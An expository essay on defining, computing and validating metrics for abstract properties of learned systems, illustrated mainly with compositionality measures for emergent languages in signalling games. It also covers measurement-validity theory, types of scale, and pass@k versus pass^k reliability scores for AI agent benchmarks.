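# Building metrics for abstract properties of learned systems: definition, computation and validation

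## What a metric is, and the three tasks of building one

People who train neural networks often want a number for some property of the trained system, such as how capable it is or how closely its messages resemble human language. A metric is a well-defined procedure for getting that number. (Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for distance functions.) The procedure is obvious for some properties but not for others, and the field of emergent communication illustrates the difference well. Researchers in this field train artificial agents in a situation where communicating helps, without giving them a language, and study the signalling code that develops. Such a code is called an emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024) reviews 181 publications on the subject.

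The vocabulary size of an emergent language is easy to measure, because anyone with a log of the agents' messages can count the distinct symbols. Compositionality is much harder to measure. A language is usually described as compositional if the meaning of a complex message is a function of the meanings of its parts. A "red car" is a car that is red, whereas a "black swan", in the sense of a rare event, is neither black nor a swan. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) points out that this description does not settle whether the meaning lies in the speaker's interpretation, the listener's, or both. It also does not limit the functions that may combine the parts. Without such a limit, even a lookup table would count, and almost any code would qualify as compositional.

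Compositionality is therefore an abstract property, meaning that its ordinary description allows several ways to quantify it, and they give different answers. A formulation is one precise definition chosen from among them. Even vocabulary size needs some definition. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), Boldt and Mortensen found that their best codes used about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 symbols available, so "vocabulary size" could mean either number. But one sentence is enough to specify which, and everyone then gets the same count.

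### The signalling game

Most of the examples to come use some version of the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The standard version has two neural networks, a sender and a receiver. In each round, the sender gets a list of numbers representing another object, such as a blue circle. It sends the receiver a message made of one symbol or a short string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The receiver also gets several objects, the blue circle and some distractors, and picks one. If it picks the blue circle, both networks receive a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights in both networks to make rewarded choices more likely.

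Because symbols are discrete, the error signal that normally trains a network cannot pass directly back from receiver to sender. Researchers instead use reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward, or replace the symbols with a continuous approximation during training.

At the start the symbols mean nothing. After enough rounds the receiver usually picks correctly, so the messages must carry something about the object, but nobody specified what. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, note that a researcher does not know where one "word" ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one context to another. Reading a few messages won't settle much, so any claim about the code has to rest on measurement.

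The easiest thing to measure is how often the agents win, but this doesn't show whether their code is compositional. Suppose there are four objects (a box and a circle, each in blue or red) and four messages (aa, ab, ba, bb). Each object can go with any message, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible codes. Only 24 of them give every object its own message, and only 8 of those are compositional in the simple sense that one letter position stands for color and the other for shape. The other 16 are arbitrary pairings. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) worked through this case in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* and observed that performance in the game cannot distinguish the 8 from the 16.

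The imbalance grows quickly. With eight colors, eight shapes and two-letter messages from an eight-letter alphabet, their formulas give about 3.3 billion compositional codes among roughly 10⁸⁹ unambiguous ones. A perfect score therefore leaves the code almost entirely undetermined, though these counts don't estimate how often compositional codes will appear, because training does not draw codes at random.

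Experiments support this. In an early one, *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained agents on pairs of photographs showing different kinds of object, where guessing would succeed half the time. The agents won every test game on photographs, but they also won 95% of games when the photographs were replaced with random noise. In a harder version, where sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, the agents did slightly better on noise (87%) than on new photographs (83%). Their symbols therefore probably didn't mean "dog" or "car". The success rates accurately measured how often the agents won, but not what their symbols referred to.

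A measure of meaning based on the sender's interpretation can disagree completely with one based on the receiver's, even when the pair always earns the maximum reward. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, a later study by Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), a sender observed one of two states and a receiver chose one of two actions, and neither could see the other's side. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward every time. The experimenters also tested what the sender would have done if it had received its own signal. Over 1,000 repetitions, it would have chosen the receiver's action only 49% of the time on average, and in about 40% of the repetitions it would almost never have done so. In those repetitions, the two agents interpreted the signals in opposite ways. When a third agent joined, average reward fell and recovered only to 0.80 of the maximum. *Cultural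 Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) uses one number for success and another for the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene.

Agents built on large language models can also communicate accurately without a compositional code. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory in a signalling game with eight objects. The most accurate pairs, which were right 83% of the time, could consult a public table of which messages had worked before. Their average score for topographic similarity, a common measure of compositionality, was −0.002, which is effectively zero, though that average covers only three runs and the runs varied a lot.

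### The three tasks

Boldt and Mortensen's review divides building a metric into three tasks. The first is to formulate the abstract property precisely, the second is to develop a practical way to compute it, and the third is to show, mathematically and empirically, that the metric accurately quantifies the property.

The second task exists because a definition often refers to things nobody has in full, such as exact probabilities or every possible message. What a researcher actually runs is an estimator, a procedure that approximates the formulation from finite data. Talebirad and colleagues, for example, computed their measures of the agents' codes from the last 50 rounds of each game. The proofs and experiments that answer to the third task are the metric's validation. (Measurement theorists have a related term, construct validity, for how far evidence and theory support reading a score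 as a measure of the intended property.)

In *Recommendations for Systematic Research on Emergent Language* (2022), Boldt and Mortensen define an evaluation metric as a metric with a value judgment attached, one that researchers ought to maximize or minimize. The slope of a regression line is a metric but not an evaluation metric, because it makes no sense to call one slope better than another without further context. Image classification accuracy is an evaluation metric, because a more accurate classifier does its job better. In *XferBench* (2024), Boldt and Mortensen shift the emphasis slightly, describing an evaluation metric as one that measures a system's overall quality and not just one property. They found many metrics in emergent communication, but hardly any that measured overall quality.

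Papers often treat a higher compositionality score as an improvement, but that needs its own argument, usually that compositional codes extend better to new objects. Lazaridou and Baroni cite several studies in which emergent languages extended to new combinations of attributes without being even weakly compositional. So a score might measure compositionality very well and still be a poor guide to which language is better.

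Any one of the three tasks can go wrong while the other two go well. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, gives an example of a bad formulation. A channel sends 1,000 random binary digits a second, and on average 1 in 100 arrives wrong. A natural way to calculate how much information gets through is to subtract the errors from the digits sent, which gives 990 bits a second. This formula is precise and easy to compute, but it measures how often the sent and received digits agree, rather than how much information gets through. Shannon tested it on a channel so noisy that the digits received have nothing to do with those sent. Half of them still match by chance, so the formula gives 500 bits a second, even though one could do equally well by discarding the channel and flipping a coin at the receiving end. The computation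 was correct, and the check worked because it exposed the error in the formulation.

XferBench illustrates the second task. It scores an emergent language by training a small language model on it, training the model further on a human language, and then measuring how badly the model predicts new text in that human language. The score is averaged over ten human languages, and lower is better. A full run takes hours, which is a problem for anyone comparing hundreds of emergent languages, so Boldt and Mortensen looked for a single human language that could stand in for all ten. Danish alone accounted for 99% of the variation in the full score, while Basque accounted for only 34%. Someone who had picked Basque without checking would have had the same definition and the same evidence for the full benchmark, but their scores would mostly have failed to track the full score.

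The third task, validation, is the easiest to skip, since a metric with a clear formula and a working program already looks finished. Several compositionality metrics had both when Korbak and colleagues tested them in 2020. According to Boldt and Mortensen's review, many of the metrics responded to basic kinds of composition, but most failed to detect more sophisticated ones. Before that test, a low score could have meant either that a code had no compositional structure or that it had a kind the metric could not detect, and computing the score more carefully would not have shown which.

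### Correlation, entropy and mutual information

Three pieces of mathematics turn up again and again in metrics of this sort, and none of them is difficult in a small case.

Correlation describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose four systems use messages of length 1, 2, 3 and 4, and succeed 40, 30, 60 and 50 percent of the time. Pearson's correlation, usually written r, starts with each value's difference from its own average. Multiplying the two differences for each system and adding the products gives 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 30. This is divided by the largest total that values with this much spread could produce, which is √(5 × 500) = 50. The result is 0.6, so longer messages tend to go with more success, though not reliably. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to the values' ranks, and here it also gives 0.6. If the 60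 were a 90, Spearman's would stay at 0.6 because the order hasn't changed, while Pearson's would drop to about 0.44.

The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The figures for Danish and Basque were calculated this way. Squaring is useful because correlations tend to sound stronger than they are. In their 2025 search, Boldt and Mortensen found a correlation of −0.40 between success in the signalling game and XferBench score. Lower scores are better, so agents that communicated well tended to have more human-like codes. But 0.40 squared is 0.16, which leaves 84% of the variation unexplained.

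Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, and no code can use fewer in the long run. The entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four letters, if all four were equally likely, and zero if the source emitted only A.

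Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where the last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is zero when the two variables are independent. Shannon used it in place of the faulty count of correct digits. In the channel with 1% errors, each digit sent carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.081 bits of that remain after the received digit is known. So 0.919 bits per digit get through, or 919 bits a second instead of the 990 first guessed. When the noise is total, the full 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is correctly 0.

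If the channel flipped every digit, counting correct digits would give zero, but the mutual information would be a full bit, because a receiver who knew about the flipping could recover everything. Mutual information doesn't depend on which symbol stands for what, as long as the relation is reliable. This makes it well suited to emergent languages, which have no correct symbol for "blue" to compare against.

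It also makes mutual information easy to overinterpret. Talebirad and colleagues computed it between each position in the message and each feature of the object (color, shape and size), and reported the best pairing. Each feature had two values, so the maximum was 1 bit. Agents that could see only their last 20 rounds averaged 0.94 bits. Picking the best of nine pairings inflates this number somewhat, but agents with other kinds of memory were scored the same way and reached only 0.32 to 0.53 bits. So in these codes, one feature could be inferred almost perfectly from one position. Yet on average three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object, and the receiver picked the right object 66% of the time from only four candidates per round.

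## Turning an abstract property into a definition

Anyone who computes mutual information from the same log of messages gets the same number, but whether that number measures communication depends on how they first defined "communicating". Political scientists faced this problem when measuring democracy, long before it came up with neural networks, and *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) gives a useful way to separate the decisions involved.

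### From a concept to a score

Adcock and Collier distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "democracy". The systematized concept is the particular meaning a researcher adopts and states explicitly. An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases against that statement, and the scores are the fourth level. In these terms, an abstract property is a background concept with more than one usable meaning, a formulation is a systematized concept, and an estimator is a kind of indicator.

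Some background concepts leave little to decide when defining them. Almost everyone means the same thing by "triangle", but people mean very different things by "democracy". The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures and deliberately left out the quality of the resulting policies. Some later scholars wanted to put social and economic outcomes back into the definition.

Suppose a democracy indicator gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for the years before 2000, when the long-governing party lost the presidency and handed over power. A critic might think the scorers misjudged Mexico's elections, which better data could settle. Or the critic might think elections are the wrong basis for judging democracy, a disagreement that more data about elections can't resolve. Adcock and Collier want critics to specify which objection they are making.

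Researchers can also revise a definition because of the scores it produces. Under procedural definitions of democracy, some civilian governments in Central and South America could score highly even though the military prevented them from controlling whole areas of policy. Many scholars responded by adding the condition that an elected government must have real power to rule.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same levels to generative AI. Their main example is measuring how much a language model demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". A researcher might narrow this to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then to particular patterns in the text, such as comparing a group to animals, to objects or to a disease. The definition is complete once it also specifies how to combine the patterns, for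 example by counting each one and adding the counts. Adding is a substantive choice because it treats one comparison to a disease as being as bad as one comparison to an object. It makes sense to ask who should do the counting and what instructions they need only after the definition is complete.

If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the error is in the definition, and hiring better annotators won't fix it. A bug that drops one of the counts from the total is an error in the indicator, and the definition may still be sound. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the indicator, which makes these errors hard to tell apart. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks that defined stereotypes so generally that crowdworkers had to rely on their own definitions. One worker might count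 a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype while another would not, and the final score mixes their definitions.

### What a definition has to settle

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives a convenient template: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. Most of the work is in specifying these four terms.

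One thing a definition must specify is what to measure. In a signalling game, it could be the messages, the networks' internal states or the agents' behavior. Boldt and Mortensen's review describes compositionality measures that differ in this respect. Topographic similarity compares the objects with the messages about them, while representation similarity analysis compares the objects with the agents' internal representations. The two measures could easily disagree, since a network might represent color and shape separately and still send arbitrary messages.

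The same choice comes up with AI agents that do office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, with a simulated customer. It scored the state of the company's database at the end and, for 30 tasks, also checked the final reply. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so checking only for plausible replies or valid commands would have missed many of them.

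A definition also has to specify whose point of view counts. A sender and a receiver can interpret the same signals in opposite ways, so what a message means can depend on which agent we choose. Wallach and colleagues mention that people with disabilities might object to a definition of demeaning text that leaves out calling them "inspirational", which an outside annotator could easily take for praise. The right definition also depends on its purpose, even for height. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, note that hair and shoes don't normally count toward a person's height but may matter in ergonomics, and that sitting height may be the relevant measure for someone who uses a wheelchair.

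The choice of inputs can change a score as much as the choice of system. For example, how much a model repeats its training data will depend on whether the prompts come from ordinary users or from an attacker trying to extract text. The researcher must also decide whether a match of 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) counts as repetition or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts.

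Defining a property also involves choosing whether to treat it as yes-or-no or graded. Political scientists have argued about whether a country either is or isn't a democracy, and Adcock and Collier advise researchers to justify their choice by the purpose of the research rather than by the meaning of the word. Turning a graded score into a yes or no requires a threshold, which can affect the results. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts an attempt as a pass if it scores at least 0.75. With a threshold of 0.70, the ranking of models by how many tasks they passed three times out of three had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the original ranking. Ignoring ties, that means about 1 pair of models in 18 changed order. With a threshold of 0.90, the correlation was 0.74, or about 1 pair in 8.

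### Scales and the arithmetic they permit

A score also has a scale, which determines what arithmetic makes sense. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale in 1946. The simplest, the nominal scale, only sorts things into categories, so one can count the members of each category but not rank the categories.

An ordinal scale puts things in order without fixing the distances between them. Suppose raters judge answers as poor, fair or good, coded 1, 2 and 3. System A gets three "fair" ratings, and system B gets two "poor" and one "good". A averages 2 and B about 1.67, so A looks better. But the codes 1, 2 and 10 preserve the order just as well, and with them A still averages 2 while B averages 4. The comparison reverses because averages depend on the distances between ratings, which nobody measured. The median rating is "fair" for A and "poor" for B under either coding.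 Medians and rank correlations such as Spearman's suit ordinal scales because they depend only on order.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Averages, differences and Pearson's correlation are meaningful, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length and entropy are both on ratio scales. Switching from bits to another unit multiplies every entropy by the same constant, which doesn't change their ratios.

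The type of scale a number is on depends on whether it is used as a count or as a measure of something abstract. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Model A answers only the easy ones correctly and scores 50%, while model B answers everything correctly and scores 100%. B gave twice as many right answers as A. But with another 100 easy questions on the test, A would have scored 75%, and B would have had only a third more right answers, although neither model had changed. Without an argument for a particular mix of questions, such percentages support little more than a ranking by ability. Likewise, a democracy score of 5 out of 10 does not mean that Mexico is half as democratic as a country that scores 10.

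### Two hard cases: "generalizes" and "can do the task"

Researchers in emergent communication often want to know whether a language generalizes, meaning roughly that it works outside the conditions in which the agents learned it. Boldt and Mortensen found that researchers use the term in several senses. The most common is success with new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, a researcher might train agents on blue circles and red boxes, then test them on a blue box, which they have never seen. Other researchers test agents with new communication partners or in new environments. Some also study generalization across linguistic structures, such as by separating syntax from semantics.

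These are different properties because each test varies something that the others hold fixed. Testing on new combinations changes the objects but keeps the same two agents, while testing with new partners changes who is communicating and can keep the same objects. A pair of agents could have a private code that handles every new combination perfectly but that no other agent understands. Generalization to new partners also depends on which other agents are available and how they were trained, so it isn't a property of a single pair.

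Defining generalization as performance on new combinations leaves open how many combinations to hold back from training. With eight colors and eight shapes there are 64 possible objects, and a researcher could hold back one or half of them. Holding back half is presumably a harder test, so two papers could both report 90% "generalization" on tests of quite different difficulty.

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so benchmark designers use several measures of whether it "can do the task". Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k.

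The share of tasks a model solves on every attempt and the share it solves at least once can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while model B has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task. Both have a pass@1 of 90%. Over four attempts, A succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, and B on 0.9⁴, or about 66%. But B succeeds at least once on 99.99% of tasks, compared with 90% for A.

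Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in some of the tasks, and it did a large set of others reliably. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind on single attempts (57.4%) but 30 points behind on completing a task all 20 times (17.6%). The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of tasks at least once and 11% every time, so its measured ability ranges from nearly all of this work to hardly any of it, depending on whether the definition requires one success or 20.

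In November 2026, Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this distinction, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on one try. They averaged only 86% on the consistency measure, which requires a model to solve all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). They scored 100% on the corresponding measure that gives credit for at least one success in four tries.

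Much of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from grouping the prompts, because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts families. A model with an independent 97% chance on every prompt would get all four variants in a family right on a single pass about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Over two passes, the expected figure would fall to 78%. The observed 86% is higher, which suggests that the top models keep failing on the same families and are dependable on the rest.

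The choice of population also affects these scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the models they scored would probably do better on easy questions in general. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, so a version with fewer images would probably have produced higher scores.

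Which definition to use depends on what happens when the model fails. If it is searching for a mathematical proof and a proof checker can test every attempt, one success in a hundred may be enough. If it is issuing refunds that nobody checks, a customer can receive the wrong amount even if the model would have got it right on another attempt.

### Is a concept anything more than its measurement?

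One shortcut is to treat the procedure as the definition, so that compositionality is whatever the compositionality program outputs. The physicist Percy Bridgman took this position, known as operationism or operationalism, about scientific concepts in general in 1927. He wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations," a statement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes and calls drastic.

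Bridgman wanted to admit only concepts that came with a procedure, to protect physics from more surprises like Einstein's result on simultaneity. Physicists had long assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, without asking how anyone would check. When Einstein asked, he found that observers in relative motion get different answers.

The standard objection to operationism, the view that a concept is nothing beyond the operations used to measure it, is that two procedures could never measure the same thing. If someone measured a room with a tape and again with a laser, tape-length and laser-length would be separate concepts, and it would make no sense to ask which instrument was more accurate. Replacing a crude instrument with a better one would change what was being measured. Philosophers now widely reject operationism, and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical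 research, lists the use of different operations among the view's main problems.

Bridgman accepted the conclusion that, strictly speaking, there are two concepts. People have measured rooms with both the tape and the laser and found that they agree, which justifies using one word for as long as the agreement lasts. But nobody can stretch a tape to the moon, so there is no such agreement at that distance. I think this is sound advice about metrics, even for those who reject the theory behind it. Scores on Danish alone tracked the full XferBench score almost perfectly for the emergent languages that Boldt and Mortensen tried, but an operationist would rightly add that the two scores might diverge for a new kind of language. The same caution applies to benchmarks with similar names. Wallach and colleagues point out that MATH and FrontierMath both serve as tests of mathematical reasoning, though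 MATH starts from problem-solving ability and FrontierMath from AI's potential contributions to research.

The reply works less well for error. Jacobs and Wallach treat each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus some error. If the errors are as likely to be high as low, averaging many measurements gets close to the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their heights, men more often and by more, so averaging won't remove the error. But calling these heights overstated requires a height distinct from the reported one. An operationist can supply it by making the tape measure the standard and treating error as disagreement with the tape.

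Defining a property by its measurement procedure works for height, because everybody accepts the tape measure. Compositionality has no accepted standard procedure, so an operationist would have a collection of scores and no basis for calling any of them mistaken. Each metric would measure the property it was named after by definition, leaving no way to test whether it did. One could still ask the separate question of whether a score predicts something useful.

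### Contested concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts as essentially contested, meaning that people who understand the word still disagree about its proper use, with good arguments on several sides. Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is such a concept, and that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about what fairness is.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labeled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, answered that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Both claims could be true, and when the groups have different rates of rearrest, no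 realistic predictor can satisfy both standards exactly. The remaining disagreement is whether fairness requires equal treatment of the people who would not have reoffended, or scores that mean the same thing for everyone. Jacobs and Wallach call this a debate about values and want it held openly, because the people the program affects can't easily take part when it is put in mathematical terms.

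A rough test of whether a dispute is about definitions or facts is whether it would continue if both sides agreed on all the data. The dispute about formulas clearly would. But COMPAS also defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and arrests depend on where the police are as well as on who commits crimes. How closely arrests track offenses is at least partly an empirical question. Arguments about fairness often contain both kinds of disagreement, so Jacobs and Wallach's point applies more to the choice of formula than to arguments about fairness as a whole.

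Compositionality is also underspecified, but it is probably not contested in Gallie's sense. Researchers could report one score for the sender's interpretation and another for the receiver's, give them different names, and lose very little. This doesn't work for fairness, because legal and institutional decisions depend on what the word means. A court that has promised fair treatment can't keep that promise by publishing two scores and leaving the choice between them open.

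Researchers also disagree about whether testing a metric can help to choose between definitions. Adcock and Collier treat that choice as separate from measurement validity. Wallach and colleagues apply the same checks to definitions as to indicators, including asking members of the groups concerned whether the definition has missed something. The two approaches differ less in practice, since Adcock and Collier also expect researchers to amend a definition when it leads to strange scores. Shannon, for example, rejected a formula for information because of the result it gave for a channel of pure noise. Adcock and Collier's stricter rule is still useful because the same compositionality metric can pass a test for the sender and fail it for the receiver. Until researchers decide whose interpretation counts, they can't tell whether the metric is good.

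## Four measures of compositionality on one small language

Deciding whose interpretation counts still leaves open what makes a code compositional. The usual starting point is a condition that the logician Richard Montague published in 1970. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, writes it as

f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)

Here x is an object with two parts, such as a red circle, f(x) is its message, and * is a fixed way of combining messages, such as writing one after the other. The message for "red circle" has to combine a message for "red" with a message for "circle". Each part has to keep the same message in every object that contains it.

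Linguists can apply this to a human language fairly directly, because a dictionary lists the pieces and a grammar gives the rules for combining them. (They usually go in the other direction, from sentences to meanings.) An emergent language comes with neither. The condition is also all or nothing, so a code with a single irregular message fails it just as a random code does. Researchers therefore use measures that give a degree of compositionality. Four of them are simple enough to work out by hand for four objects and three made-up languages:

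| Object | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ac | ac | aa |
| red square | ad | bd | aa |
| blue circle | bc | ad | aa |
| blue square | bd | bc | aa |

In A, the first letter gives the color and the second gives the shape, so A meets Montague's condition. B also has a separate message for every object, and its first letter gives the shape. But its second letter is c for the red circle and the blue square, and d for the other two objects. If * means writing one piece after another, B fails the condition, because the piece for "red" would have to be c in one message and d in another. C has the same message for every object.

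All four measures use only the sender's messages, so they leave out how the receiver interprets them.

### Topographic similarity

Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced topographic similarity in 2006, and by 2020 it had become the standard measure of compositionality in emergent languages, according to Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. The idea is that similar objects should get similar messages. For every pair of objects, one measures how far apart the objects are and how far apart their messages are, then takes Spearman's correlation between the two lists:

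topsim = ρ(distance between objects, distance between messages)

The simplest distance is Hamming distance, which counts the places where two things differ. A red circle and a blue circle are 1 apart, and so are ac and bc. The four objects make six pairs:

| Pair | Objects | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
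| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The column for A matches the column for the objects exactly, so A scores 1. For B, both columns average 4/3. Multiplying each pair's two differences from the average and adding the products gives −2/3. Dividing this by 4/3, the largest total possible with this much spread, gives a correlation of −0.5. Using ranks doesn't change the result because each column has only two distinct values. In C, the message distances never vary, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the score is undefined.

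The definition lets the researcher choose both distances. For messages, the usual choice is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still uses it. On A, B and C, edit distance gives the same numbers as Hamming distance.

The choice of distance between objects can change topographic similarity a great deal. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) trained agents to exchange messages about a ball's elasticity and friction, each with five levels. It measured the distance between two balls with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in level, but the distance between messages was still a count of differing symbols. An ideal code would have one position for elasticity,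 one for friction and a separate symbol for each level. Changing the friction by one level or by four would replace exactly one symbol, so the message distances can't match the object distances. Over the 25 possible balls, this code has a topographic similarity of only about 0.61, whereas it would score 1 with Hamming distance for both objects and messages. To interpret a reported score of 0.6, a reader therefore needs to know which distances the paper used.

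### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Chaabouni and colleagues wanted measures that were more "opinionated" about what a compositional code looks like. Their positional disentanglement, or posdis, is high when each position in the message carries information about one attribute and no others. For each position j, one computes the mutual information between the symbol there, s_j, and every attribute. Call the attribute with the highest value a₁ and the runner-up a₂. Then, for messages of length L,

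posdis = (1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j)

where H(s_j) is the entropy of the symbol in that position.

In A, the first letter carries 1 bit about color and 0 about shape, and its entropy is 1 bit, so it contributes (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second letter carries 1 bit about shape and 0 about color, so it also contributes 1, and A scores 1. B's first letter contributes 1 too. Its second letter is c for one object of each color and d for the other, and the same holds for each shape, so on its own it carries no information about either. It contributes 0, and B scores 0.5. Chaabouni and colleagues ignore positions that never vary. Neither position varies in C, so C has no score.

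Other papers use the same name for a different formula. Kaszyński divides by the largest mutual information, I(s_j; a₁), plus a tiny constant, instead of by the entropy. This makes no difference for A or B, and it gives C a score of 0. But a symbol that matches the object's color 60% of the time and is otherwise noise carries only about 0.03 bits about color and nothing about shape. That position contributes 0.03 with entropy in the denominator but nearly 1 with Kaszyński's formula, as if it were a reliable color word.

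Kaszyński's training runs fell into two clusters, and the cutoff for calling a run compositional sits in the gap between them, at 0.4. B would pass with 0.5, even though neither of its letters reveals the color without the other. (Kaszyński reports qualitatively the same results with a cutoff of 0.5.)

A language can also score high without covering every attribute. A language that sends ac for both red objects and bd for both blue ones doesn't encode shape, but it has a perfect posdis of 1 because each letter carries information about color alone.

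Some languages don't rely on position. "Cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats", and Chaabouni and colleagues proposed bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, for codes of this kind. It replaces the symbol in each position with a count n_v of how often symbol v occurs anywhere in the message, and averages over the V symbols in the alphabet:

bosdis = (1/V) Σ_v [I(n_v; a₁) − I(n_v; a₂)] / H(n_v)

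A and B have the same scores on bosdis as on posdis, 1 and 0.5, because each letter appears in only one position. Two other codes score 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. Reversing two of A's messages gives ac, da, cb and bd. Each letter still has one meaning, so bosdis is 1, but posdis is 0 because each position now has a different letter for every object and is therefore equally informative about color and shape. (Topographic similarity is undefined for this code because every pair of messages is the same distance apart, 2.) The code aa, ab, ba, bb has a posdis of 1 but a bosdis of 0, because the number of a's in a message is equally informative about color and shape.

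Alphabet size and message length also affect these scores. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that a good measure should not depend on how many messages were available to a language, but they found that topographic similarity and bosdis both fell clearly as that number grew.

### Context independence

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed a measure that matches symbols to concepts such as "red" or "circle". For each concept c, one finds the symbol v_c that most strongly predicts it, meaning the one with the highest p(c|v). The score multiplies the match in the two directions and averages over all the concepts:

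CI = average over c of p(v_c|c) × p(c|v_c)

The score is 1 if the sender always uses the same symbol for each concept and never uses that symbol for another concept. Synonyms lower the score because if a sender uses two symbols for "blue", neither occurs every time the object is blue.

These probabilities can be defined in more than one way. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) uses a simple convention in which p(v|c) is the probability that the message contains v anywhere, given that the object has property c, and p(c|v) is the reverse. Every concept in A then scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the whole language also scores 1. In B, "circle" always goes with a and "square" with b, so those two concepts score 1 each. Each of the four letters occurs in half of the messages for red objects, and half of the messages containing that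 letter are for red objects, so "red" scores ½ × ½ = ¼. "Blue" scores the same, and B averages (1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼)/4 = 0.625.

C scores 0.5, since a occurs in every message and half of those messages are for red objects, half for circles, and so on. The score is this high only because there are two colors and two shapes. With 25 of each, as in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, a language with only one message would score 0.04.

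Bogin and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities with IBM Model 1, an early machine-translation method that matches words in one language to words in another. It divides the probability for the symbol a equally among the four concepts, so p(c|a) is ¼ for each and C scores 0.25. A and B keep their scores of 1 and 0.625. Bogin and colleagues also warn that the score depends on the number of symbols and concepts, so comparisons are only fair when both are equal.

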